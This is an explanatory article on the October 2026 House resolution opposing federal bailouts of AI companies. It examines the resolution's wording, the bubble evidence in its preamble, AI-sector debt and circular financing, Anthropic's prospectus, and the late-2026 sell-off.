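# The October 2026 House resolution against bailouts for AI companies

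## The resolution, its sponsors and why it was written

Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, both Democrats, introduced House Resolution 1642, which is nonbinding, in the United States House on 29 October 2026. It addresses what the federal government should do if the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) ends in a crash. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips that run AI systems, and the sponsors doubt that the income from AI will cover the debt. If the market collapses, they want Congress to refuse to bail out the AI companies and the financial institutions exposed to them, and to support the workers, retirees and households it harms.

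Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organized left wing of the House Democrats. Waters is the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, which handles banking law. Eleven other Democrats joined them as cosponsors on the day the resolution was introduced.

### What the text asks for

The magazine The American Prospect posted a U.S. House draft of the resolution the day before it was introduced. Under the draft's first numbered clause, the House would oppose any measure to rescue insolvent AI-related firms or to shield their senior executives from accountability for reckless conduct. The House would also oppose special assistance from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (which insures bank deposits) to such firms, or to financial firms exposed to them. That assistance includes emergency lending under section 13(3) of the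 Federal Reserve Act, which lets the central bank lend beyond its ordinary loans to banks; money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury fund created to steady the dollar; direct injections of capital; and debt guarantees. Finally, the House would oppose using any other federal money to keep an insolvent AI firm out of bankruptcy.

Under the second clause, AI firms that fail should instead wind down or reorganize in ordinary bankruptcy. Failed financial firms should go through orderly resolution, in which a federal authority winds the firm down under statute. Executives who took excessive risks or broke the law should pay penalties and hand back their gains. The rest is a program of public support, which *'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) summarizes from the introduced text: federal spending to create jobs and protect state and local payrolls, unemployment insurance, food and housing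 aid, and protection for pension savers. The program also includes automatic stabilizers, which are taxes and benefits that support incomes in a downturn without a new vote of Congress.

The resolution's wording is less precise than its message. The title covers companies "facing insolvency or financial collapse", but the first clause covers only AI firms that are "insolvent". The clause also refers to "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms or financial firms with exposure to the artificial intelligence ...", which leaves unclear whether the financial firms must be insolvent too. If they need not be, the House would object to an emergency loan that kept a sound bank running through a panic, simply because the bank held some data-center debt. The title also rules out "exceptional regulatory support", such as an exemption from a capital rule, but the clause doesn't list regulatory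 relief among its tools, so that relief would have to fall under "or otherwise".

The clause also does not define an AI-related firm. The term might cover only companies that build AI models, or it might include chip designers, cloud providers and data center owners. These ambiguities would be serious defects in a statute, because a court would have to resolve them, but they matter less in a statement of opinion. A future official could still use them to argue that a particular rescue falls outside what the House condemned.

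### What a sense-of-the-House resolution is

A sense-of-the-House resolution states the opinion of the House alone. It changes no law and doesn't need approval from the Senate or the president. If the House adopted this one, the Federal Reserve could still make the kind of loans the House had opposed.

Members use the form often and for many purposes. In January 2026 Representatives Bryan Steil, a Republican, and Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, submitted *H. Res. 1007* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a sense-of-the-House resolution on the use of AI in financial services and housing, which went to the Financial Services Committee. A concurrent resolution, by contrast, states a position for both chambers and needs both to agree. In one example, from the Congressional Record (2025) for 21 November 2025, the House, "the Senate concurring", was to resolve that "Congress denounces socialism in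 all its forms".

Adopting the resolution would establish the House's opinion about what Congress must do. It would not bind anyone, despite the "must" in its title. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes the measure less precisely, as one that would establish Congress's position.

Like most such resolutions, this one has a preamble, made up of paragraphs that begin "Whereas" and give reasons, and resolving clauses, which are numbered after the word "Resolved" and state the position. In the draft, the preamble is much the longer part, at 23 paragraphs. Six cover the crashes of 2000 and 2008 and their toll on jobs, wages and homes, ten describe the AI market and the government's handling of it, six criticize the 2008 rescue, and the last concerns electricity bills. If a figure in the preamble turned out to be wrong, the position in the resolving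 clauses would stay the same. A member might also accept the position while thinking that AI is not a bubble, on the ground that the government should not rescue failed technology companies whatever made them fail.

### Bailouts, insolvency and moral hazard

A bailout is government money, lending or guarantees that keep a failing firm or its lenders from bearing its losses. In 1971, for example, Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans (about $1.9 billion in 2026 dollars) to Lockheed, a heavily indebted aircraft and weapons maker, as Matthew Scherer recounts in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. A year earlier, Congress had refused similar help to the Penn Central railroad. Penn Central filed for bankruptcy, and Congress then passed laws to salvage the useful parts of the network. One result was Amtrak, the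 national passenger railroad. Casar and Waters propose a similar approach for AI, in which the company fails and the government deals with the consequences.

Some writers use "bailout" more broadly. Scherer uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief, protection from foreign competition or exemption from regulations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, goes further. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* says the government "has already started bailing out the AI industry" and cites federal investments in AI companies, tax subsidies for data centers and official help with foreign sales. These are subsidies to an expanding industry. They may be unwise, and they may make a later rescue more likely by giving the government a stake in the outcome,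 but no company was about to fail without them. The resolution's first clause concerns insolvent firms and firms heading for bankruptcy, so the House could adopt the resolution and leave every measure on AI Now's list in place.

An insolvent firm owes more than it owns. A company with a data center worth $4 billion and debts of $6 billion is insolvent, even if it is still paying its bills on time. An illiquid firm owns more than it owes but lacks the cash to pay debts now due. If the same company's data center were worth $10 billion, but it could not raise the cash for a $500 million payment due on Friday, it would be illiquid. A short loan would save the illiquid company, and the lender would get its money back. The same loan to the insolvent company would only postpone the failure, and might let some creditors avoid losses at the public's expense.

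In a panic, illiquidity and insolvency are hard to tell apart, because a firm's assets are worth only what somebody will pay for them that week. According to Scherer, the response to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began by mistaking insolvency for illiquidity. The Federal Reserve offered banks as much short-term credit as they wanted, but many institutions did not have enough assets to cover their debts, and credit could not fix that. The same problem would arise with data centers, because their value depends on forecasts of how much computing AI customers will want. An official who wanted to help a struggling AI company would therefore have good reason to call it illiquid, and the resolution leaves room for this by repeatedly using the word "insolvent".

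Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when one expects someone else to bear the losses. Scherer's example is the airlines, which received federal aid after the attacks of September 2001. In the decade before the COVID-19 pandemic, they paid out 96 percent of their free cash flow to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks instead of building reserves, and in 2020 the government rescued them again. Scherer infers that the airlines had correctly counted on a second rescue. The payouts are documented, but the motive is harder to establish, since companies with no hope of federal help also buy back shares in good years. The example does show that the first rescue, which had few lasting conditions, did nothing to make the industry sturdier before the next shock.

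### The "backstop" remark and the calls to refuse a rescue

The idea of an AI bailout entered public debate in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. According to Scherer, Friar cited AI's economic importance and the need to keep ahead of China. In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis quote her as saying that a backstop could "really drop the cost of the financing but also increase the loan-to-value".

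Loan-to-value is the share of an asset's price that a lender will finance, and a government guarantee would raise it. In a hypothetical case, a data center costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, a cautious lender might lend $6 billion and require the owners to put up the other $4 billion. If the business fails and the center sells for $5 billion, the owners lose $4 billion and the lender loses $1 billion. With a guarantee, the lender is no longer at risk and might lend $9 billion at a lower interest rate, so the owners need only $1 billion. After the same failure and sale, the owners lose $1 billion, the lender loses nothing and the government pays $4 billion. The total loss is still $5 billion, but the public bears most of it, so the owners and the lender have much less reason to check whether the center will make enough money to justify its cost.

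| Who bears the $5 billion loss | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lender | $1 billion | nothing |
| Government | nothing | $4 billion |

Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, and so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis report that he also maintained that talk of a backstop did not imply that the company would ask for or accept a bailout. They call this gaslighting, which is too strong, because giving a guarantee to a healthy project differs from rescuing one that has failed. But a guarantee costs the public money only when the borrower cannot pay, and it then works like a bailout that the government has already committed to and cannot refuse.

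Later the same month Sacks wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth, and added: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." When readers took this as preparation for a rescue, he said he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout". The post did not propose one, but it contained the premise governments have usually used to justify bailouts, that an industry's failure would hurt people who had no part in it. This partly explains why his earlier assurance did not settle the matter.

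The two parties briefly appeared to agree that the government should not bail out AI companies. On 18 November 2025 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told a House hearing that "we should not be entertaining a bailout", Common Dreams reported. Quartz observed that she and the White House both opposed rescuing the AI giants. They differed over whether the White House should be believed. On the day of the hearing Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote a letter, quoted by ScheerPost (2025), about possible plans to "use taxpayer dollars to prop up OpenAI and other AI companies". She cited the administration's close ties with AI executives and donors, including millions of dollars in gifts toward President Trump's new White House ballroom. Those ties suggest a motive for a bailout but fall well short of showing that one was planned.

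Groups that shared Warren's suspicion turned to Congress. The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* proposes that members of Congress announce plainly that failing AI firms will not be bailed out. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, West (2026) told senators that they had an obligation to intervene before an economic crisis occurred, and listed stopping a bailout of the industry among the steps to take.

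Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis made a mainly political case in their essay of 13 August, which also appeared on the website of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that scrutinizes executive branch appointments. They argue that voters punish whoever holds power when the rich are rescued and escape the consequences. They cite polling by the Pew Research Center in which 47 percent of respondents wrongly attributed the bank bailout, signed by George W. Bush, to the Obama administration. They also argue that rescued industries do not show gratitude. After the Biden administration protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, including many technology and cryptocurrency investors, the crypto industry spent record sums to help elect Donald Trump. When AI companies ask for a bailout, Democrats could give them money in the name of stability, take a share of ownership in return for it, or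 refuse. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis want Democrats to refuse and to say so publicly.

Their economic reassurance is that bankruptcy wipes out only the shareholders, while the data centers and the intellectual property survive. They are right that these assets survive, and this is important, but they leave out the creditors, who also lose money when a company owes more than it owns. In the AI boom, many of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system with little public disclosure. Scherer traces part of their money to insurance companies and pension funds. Congress would find it harder to refuse help if a bankruptcy cut into retirement savings than if it cost only founders their fortunes, because the people asking would be much more sympathetic. This may be why the sponsors of the resolution put pension holders first among those to protect.

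Scherer's report, which draws on market data from March 2026, is the most systematic of these efforts. He tries to answer the pleas for an AI bailout before anyone makes them. He finds that companies seeking bailouts in the past argued both that they were important and that they deserved help. Lockheed argued that the country could not do without it, and the banks argued in 2008 that their fall would drag down others. Companies claim to deserve help because they are sound and merely short of cash, or because an outside shock hurt them through no fault of their own, as the airlines could say after September 2001. Scherer replies that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that technology companies are unlike banks, so their collapse would not spread in the same way. He adds that other policies would deal with any damage from a crash better than a bailout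 would.

The comparison with banks is the strongest part of this argument, at least for companies that build models or sell computing. A bank holds other institutions' money, and its bankruptcy can freeze the accounts of people who never chose to take a risk on it, whereas an AI company's customers would lose a service. The comparison is weaker for the companies' lenders, whose losses could spread through the financial system.

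The argument against strategic importance is weaker, because it relies on doubts about the technology that better systems could remove. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Scherer treats this as a failed forecast. Amodei's date was wrong, but his prediction could still come true later. As the systems become more capable, it will be easier for a company to make the case that Lockheed made.

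Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis give a better answer to that plea in their essay. If the chips, buildings and models survive the bankruptcy, the country can keep the technology without keeping its present owners. Their optimism that a company's engineers and customers would stay through a long court case is untested.

### From draft to introduction

The resolution became public on Wednesday, 28 October 2026, when *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* (Dayen, 2026) reported on it in The American Prospect. Luckey gives the same date. Anthropic had released the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public two days earlier. The resolution was formally introduced on Thursday, 29 October, the date on both leading sponsors' press releases. Five days later, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

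The draft has blanks where the number and the committee of referral would go, and it names Casar alone as the member submitting it. By the time of introduction Waters had become co-leader, and the measure had its number. The other original cosponsors, as the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) lists them, are:

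- Danny Davis, Jesús "Chuy" García, Delia Ramirez and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois
- André Carson of Indiana and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan
- Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania
- Analilia Mejia of New Jersey
- Brad Sherman of California and Pramila Jayapal of Washington

Despite the apparent agreement of November 2025, no Republican signed on to the resolution, which blames deregulation for the 2008 crisis and accuses the administration of conflicts of interest. Thirteen outside organizations endorsed it.

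In substance, the introduced text closely follows the draft. Manríquez quotes the passage on section 13(3), the Exchange Stabilization Fund and the other tools in the same words, and the figures he takes from the preamble match the draft's. The resolution differs more from its publicity than from the draft. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) describes the measure as one that "urges the Federal Government" to oppose rescues, whereas in the resolving clauses the House itself opposes them. The release also omits financial firms from its list of those the sponsors would deny special assistance, though these are the firms that emergency lending is meant for.

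In the same release, Casar explained the resolution by saying that technology billionaires were making reckless bets and "now they expect taxpayers to bail them out if those bets go bad". The closest thing to proof of that expectation is Friar's remark, which OpenAI withdrew. Waters made a more careful argument that doesn't depend on evidence of what anyone in the industry is planning. She said that with so much borrowed money in the boom and warning signs growing, the companies and Wall Street "should not expect taxpayers to rescue them".

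The resolution is part of a wider program that includes the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced with Foushee and Representative Sara Jacobs of California. According to Common Dreams, the bill would tax the largest AI companies to fund an agency that creates jobs to offset layoffs. It addresses the harm to workers if AI succeeds, while the resolution deals with the harm if the investment in AI fails.

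Manríquez also argues that members who wait for a crash might find a rescue under way before they are consulted. The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve's board can together approve section 13(3) lending, and the Treasury secretary can draw on the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's consent. Neither step needs a new vote of Congress. Casar wants a floor vote early in the next Congress, for which he would have to reintroduce the resolution.

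## The preamble's case that AI is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices far beyond what an asset's future earnings can justify, and it lasts as long as buyers expect to resell at a higher price. To show that AI is in a bubble, the sponsors would have to compare the prices of AI companies with the profits those companies can reasonably expect. Most of the preamble's figures instead measure the companies' size and debt, which better indicate how much damage a crash would do than whether one is coming.

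### Share prices and the size of the largest firms

The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives draft credit AI-related stocks with "as much as 75 percent" of investors' gains in the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of large American companies, since October 2022. The number almost certainly comes from the bank J.P. Morgan. EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2026) cites a September 2025 report from the bank. In *Smothering Heights*, the annual outlook from the bank's asset management arm, Cembalest (2026) gives a range of 65 to 75 percent for 42 "companies linked to generative AI", a phrase the preamble repeats almost word for word. Both figures are measured from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

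Cembalest's 42 companies are 28 technology firms, eight electricity suppliers and six makers of heavy equipment. By December 2025 their share prices had risen 190 percent, against 26 percent for the rest of the index. The list is generous because it includes Apple, Tesla and Uber and counts all their gains, though much of their income comes from phones, cars and taxi rides. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, uses nearly the same list and concedes that no such list is perfect. "As much as 75 percent" is therefore a fair upper estimate of what AI-linked companies contributed, but not of what AI itself contributed. Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d’IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026) reports a later J.P. Morgan calculation that puts the share at 67 percent since January 2024.

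The sponsors leave out profits, which rose 153 percent at the same 42 companies. Share prices became 2.9 times as high while profits became about 2.5 times as high, so investors were paying roughly 15 percent more for each dollar of profit than in 2022, a modest increase for a bubble. For the rest of the index, the increase was about 6 percent.

The same paragraph of the preamble states that the stock market's price-to-earnings ratio, the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share, is almost as high as it was at the peak of the 1990s technology bubble. Whether this is true depends on which profits are used. Yardeni QuickTakes, a market research letter, uses the profits that analysts expect over the coming year and gets 21.1 for the index and 24.3 for its technology companies, a gap of about three points. In the late 1990s the gap was around 20. Cembalest also finds that technology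 valuations are roughly half their dot-com peak. The sponsors may have meant a ratio based on average profits over the past ten years, which is high whenever profits have grown quickly. They do not name their measure, but the claim is wrong for technology stocks when expected profits are used.

They also argue that AI share prices "have inflated even more than the tech giants of the 1990s". As evidence, they say one firm is worth about 16 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, whereas the leading technology firm of the 1990s never reached 6 percent. The firm is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. It reached a value of $5 trillion in October 2025 (Marketplace, *Should Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation set off alarm bells?*, 2025) and $5.5 trillion the next May (Duprey, *Nvidia Hits $5.5 Trillion*, 2026). The preamble's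 other totals imply a GDP of about $33 trillion, 16 percent of which is $5.3 trillion, so the figure holds for most of the year before the resolution.

The 1990s leader is probably Cisco, a maker of network equipment that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company*). Cisco was then worth a little over $500 billion, or between 5 and 6 percent of an economy of about $10 trillion. Microsoft was worth about $620 billion a few months earlier, or just above 6 percent.

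Duprey calls this kind of comparison imperfect because it divides a stock, an amount at one moment, by a flow, an amount per year. Market value is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect a company ever to make, while GDP is a country's output per year. Dividing one by the other gives a length of time, so 16 percent of GDP means that Nvidia was worth about 58 days of American output, not that it produced 16 percent of that output. Nvidia also sells all over the world, while GDP covers one country. The ratio cannot show that a price has "inflated", because a company with enormous profits ought to be worth a lot. The Irish Times' *AI bubble?* (2026) judged Nvidia not obviously expensive in October 2026, when it was near its peak.

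The ratio does show scale, and it allows comparison across decades without correcting for inflation or growth. It also indicates how much wealth can disappear. By 20 November 2026 Nvidia was 46 percent below its October record and had lost $2.7 trillion in value (Phillips 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*). That loss equals about 8 percent of GDP, a larger share than Cisco's entire value at its height. The fall also made the sponsors' figure of 16 percent out of date within a month, since Nvidia's remaining value was closer to 10 percent of GDP.

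The preamble also claims that ten or fewer AI-related firms are together worth more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of GDP. The total is plausible, since Duprey's figures for Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft in May add up to $17.6 trillion, which leaves $9.4 trillion for the other six. But the percentage has the same defect as the one for Nvidia, and the sponsors conclude from it that the economy depends on these firms, which market value cannot show.

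The evidence of concentration is better. According to Fortune (2026), the ten largest companies in the index make up 41 percent of its market value but earn 34 percent of its profits, so investors pay about a third more for a dollar of profit at those ten than elsewhere in the index. *Market Concentration from Railroads to AI* (Thompson, 2026) puts ten big AI firms at about 39 percent of the index, just under the 41 percent that technology, media and telecom shares reached in the late 1990s. Railroads reached about 63 percent in the 19th century. After the 1990s peak, the top ten's share fell by roughly half within five years.

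The sponsors could have made a stronger case that the economy depends on AI for spending and jobs. According to EconoFact, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that capital spending on AI accounted for 39 percent of economic growth in 2025. But the economist James Hamilton points out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that imported equipment doesn't add to GDP. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Much of the AI spending goes abroad, so its net contribution to growth is smaller than the 39 percent estimate suggests. A halt in spending would still hurt the economy, though foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss.

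### Factories, electricity bills and the White House adviser

Three other claims concern the boom's side effects and the government's conduct. All three could be true even if the industry has a sound future.

The sponsors argue that AI diverts investment from other productive uses, then note that investment in factory construction in mid-2026 was more than 25 percent below its 2024 peak. The figure probably comes from the Census Bureau's monthly estimate of construction spending, which has a line for manufacturing. Comparing with 2024 makes the argument look stronger than it is. Federal subsidies for chip and battery plants, enacted in 2022, had pushed factory building to a record by 2024, and some decline was due as builders finished those plants. Credit was also expensive, which discourages construction of every kind. Mon Guide Finance puts the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds at about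 5.3 percent in October 2026, among the highest since 2002. Data centers may well have made the decline worse by competing for electricians, transformers and loans, but a fall from a subsidized peak isn't enough to show that they did.

The sponsors claim that consumers pay higher electricity bills and subsidize the AI buildout. Whether they do depends on how regulators divide the costs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on new lines and power plants for a data center. If the data center's rates cover only $60 million, other customers pay the remaining $40 million, which is a subsidy. If its rates cover the full $100 million and contribute to the cost of the existing grid, household bills can fall. The independent market monitor for PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, has attributed billions of dollars in higher costs to data center demand. This supports the sponsors'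 claim in that region, but the claim is too broad for the whole country. A bubble would also create the risk that a utility builds for a data center that then closes or never opens, leaving the remaining customers with the cost.

The third claim is about David Sacks, the former White House adviser. The sponsors write that he was "personally invested" in at least 449 companies "with ties to" AI while he worked to remove obstacles to the industry. The number matches a New York Times investigation from late 2025, which counted holdings through his venture capital firm as well as his own. The word "personally" obscures that distinction, and "ties to" could include any software company that has added an AI feature. The count also doesn't show how much money was at stake. The conflict of interest is still a reasonable concern, because an official with hundreds of such holdings gains from almost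 any policy that favors the industry. It is relevant to whether the government would judge a bailout request fairly, but it isn't evidence that AI shares are overpriced.

### Debt and the revenue to repay it

According to the preamble, AI-related firms hold "trillions of dollars in debt", much of it from private credit funds, which disclose little. Particle.news' *AI Leaders Power Most of 2026 S&P 500 Gains, Jefferies Says* (2026), a summary of research by the investment bank Jefferies, puts AI-related borrowing lower, at roughly $1.4 trillion. To reach "trillions", the sponsors would need a wider definition, perhaps one that counts every debt of every company with an AI business. The preamble's description of the private credit share, "much of which", is just as imprecise. Fortune reports that AI companies account for about half of all new investment-grade bonds, which trade in public markets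 with regular disclosure.

The biggest companies can also take on a lot of debt. Cembalest finds that his 28 technology firms made up half of the index's market value at the end of 2025 but only 5 percent of its net debt, which is debt minus cash. Many of them had more cash than debt. The combined figure includes weak borrowers, however, and he singles out Oracle. OpenAI promised to pay Oracle $60 billion a year for computing when OpenAI did not earn that much and Oracle had not built the facilities.

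The sponsors' word "opaque" fits some of the arrangements well. To build its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, Meta set up a joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm specializing in private credit. Meta owns 20 percent, and Blue Owl owns 80 percent through an entity that borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the center from 2029 on four-year renewable leases, and it has guaranteed the building's value in case it leaves and a sale does not raise enough to repay the lenders. The lenders therefore depend on Meta in most scenarios, but the rating agency S&P does not count the $27 billion as Meta's debt. When Cembalest added it back, Meta's net debt rose from 37 to 63 percent of its yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, compared with about 200 percent for the typical company in the index. Meta had obscured its borrowing but could easily afford it. An investor would have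 to repeat this calculation for each borrower to find the ones that can't afford their debt.

The sponsors also claim that borrowing for data centers is "multiples higher than projected revenues", but they do not say whose revenues, or over how many years. This again compares a total debt with income over a period, and a large multiple is normal for assets that last. A family with a $400,000 mortgage and an income of $100,000 has borrowed four times its yearly income. The important question is how long the asset keeps earning. A data center built with $8 billion of borrowed money that earns $1 billion a year after expenses needs eight years to repay the principal alone. The building will last that long, but the chips inside, which are much of the cost, may be obsolete sooner. Comparing yearly debt payments with yearly income would have been more informative.

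### Circular financing

The preamble also criticizes regulators for failing to scrutinize "circular financing mechanisms". In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company.
2. The AI company spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make.
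3. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and investors bid up its shares.

The chipmaker now has $3 billion less in cash and a stake in the AI company, and no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company finds paying customers, the stake will be valuable and the deal will have been a sensible way to help a young business grow. Otherwise, the stake will be worthless and the sales that impressed investors will not recur. Investors risk counting the same demand twice, once in the chipmaker's sales and again in the AI company's value.

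Real deals vary the pattern. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with processors that draw 6 gigawatts of power. If OpenAI meets certain milestones, it may buy up to 10 percent of AMD at one cent per share. The supplier is giving shares to its customer, which amounts to a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. UBS's *AI deal powers US equities to record high* describes how the announcement helped lift the American stock market.

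In addition to its investments, Nvidia has disclosed up to $118 billion in guarantees, including $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia equipment for OpenAI, South (2026) reports in *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* He thinks the most bubble-like part of the story is that a supplier is helping to finance its own buyers. The guarantees resemble the federal backstop that Sarah Friar suggested in 2025, except that Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk instead of taxpayers. They make it easier for customers to borrow now, but concentrate the losses in one company if customers cannot pay.

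The scale of circular financing is hard to judge. Three direct customers brought in 36 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its third quarter, so trouble at one of them would hurt Nvidia. But its data center business sold $107.6 billion of products in that quarter, and the guarantees cover years of construction, so most of its sales must still come from customers that pay with their own cash or money from other lenders.

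### Anthropic's prospectus

The sponsors complain that the costs and revenues of major AI firms "are not publicly available". This was already out of date for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had published its prospectus three days before they introduced the resolution.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Dayen puts the increase at 1,300 percent, which would make it 14 times the figure for a year earlier. The company's operating loss, which is what remains after subtracting the costs of running the business from its revenue, was $693 million, so it spent about $1.04 for every dollar it took in. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but about $80 billion of that arose outside its operations and was not a cost of running Claude. The company attributed much of the net loss to an accounting change, and a loss of that kind need not involve any cash leaving the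 business.

Anthropic's commitments are a more serious matter. Over about ten years it has agreed to buy computing and chips for between $518 billion and $807 billion, depending on what one counts. As much as 80 percent of this is payable whether Anthropic uses the computing or not. If the company spread the payments evenly and its revenue stayed at the pace of early 2026, or $32.6 billion a year, the sums would look like this:

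| | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $518 billion | $807 billion |
| Average per year over ten years | $51.8 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Multiple of yearly revenue | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Dayen makes the comparison look much worse by calculating that Anthropic owes between $113 and $200 for every dollar of its 2025 revenue. He is comparing ten years of bills with one year of revenue, from before most of the growth. He also describes the money as owed to creditors, but most of it is payment for services that Anthropic has not yet received.

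A skeptic can still make a strong case from the filing. If revenue stopped growing, the fixed part of the commitments could come to $41 billion a year even on the lower total, which is more than the company's current revenue. The operating loss is small partly because most of these bills have not arrived. An optimist can reply that revenue has just grown fourteenfold and now needs only to double, or to quadruple for the company to be comfortable. Both accept the figures in the prospectus but disagree about sales in 2030.

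The filing also shows how trouble at Anthropic could spread to other companies. Broadcom is due $161 billion, Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion, Nvidia $86 billion and Microsoft $31 billion. These amounts add up to $499 billion, nearly all of the lower total. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so if it failed they would lose both a stake and a customer.

### Whether demand justifies the spending

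The usual defense of AI share prices is that profits have kept up with them. Jefferies finds that analysts have raised their profit forecasts for AI companies by more than 30 percent since mid-2025, and that the group trades at about 25 times expected earnings. Cembalest adds that the dot-com market was full of young companies without profits, while today's leaders have much higher profit margins than the average firm. Until recently, he says, they also paid for most of their construction out of income.

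This defense is incomplete because the profits of a company like Nvidia come from other companies' spending on data centers. If those customers decide that they have built too much, its sales will fall, and so will the earnings that made its shares look cheap. A supplier's low price-to-earnings ratio during a construction boom can mean that investors don't expect the boom to last. Whether AI is a bubble therefore depends on whether the people and businesses that use it will pay enough to justify the spending.

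So far the gains have gone mainly to the suppliers. According to J.P. Morgan figures reported by Mon Guide Finance, profits at 55 companies in the AI supply chain have more than quadrupled since March 2023. They rose by about 25 percent at the 190 companies that use AI most heavily, and by about 30 percent at moderate users. If AI were already making its users much more profitable, profits should have grown faster at the heavy users than at the moderate ones. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, concluded in October 2026 that AI had produced no financial payoff for American companies outside technology, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). But profits are a weak test of demand, because businesses may pay for a tool that their competitors also have and pass the savings on to customers.

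The mid-2026 results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, support both sides of the argument. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud business had impressive revenue and a fast-growing backlog of orders, but that in the same quarter the company spent more cash than it generated for the first time since it went public. Orders are better evidence than forecasts because customers have signed for them, but some of those orders come from AI companies such as Anthropic that must first earn the money to pay for them.

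J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026), published in mid-November, takes the middle position that the buildout will probably need wider adoption and stronger revenue to justify its cost. That seems right, and Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that such revenue can appear quickly. But $16.3 billion in half a year is small beside the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data center business took in over three months. The comparison overstates the shortfall, because other companies sell AI too and some use it to improve their existing businesses, but it still gives an idea of how much growth the builders have already paid for.

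### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Standard and Poor's 500 closed at a record of about 7,819 on 6 October 2026. By 20 November, three weeks after Casar and Waters introduced the resolution, it had fallen about 11 percent, to just under 6,960. Tangermann (2026) notes in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost more than 4.5 percent that day, two days after Anthropic went public. Nvidia fell 14 percent on 20 November and 23 percent over the week. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, calls the week's loss of about $900 billion the largest on record for any company.

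Investors had general reasons to sell, mainly doubts about whether AI spending could last and how much of it relied on debt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was examining the company's accounting. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) links that day's drop to the report. According to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), Reuters could not establish which accounting issues were involved and noted that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing. The inquiry weakens the sponsors' complaint that regulators have left the industry's finances alone.

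A fall in price shows that investors now expect lower profits, or want a higher return for the risk of waiting for them. The old price may still have been reasonable, because the sellers in November knew things that the buyers in early October did not. Nvidia's business was also growing. Three days before the worst of the fall, the company reported that its data center revenue had more than doubled in a year. Its shares ended the week at 13 times earnings.

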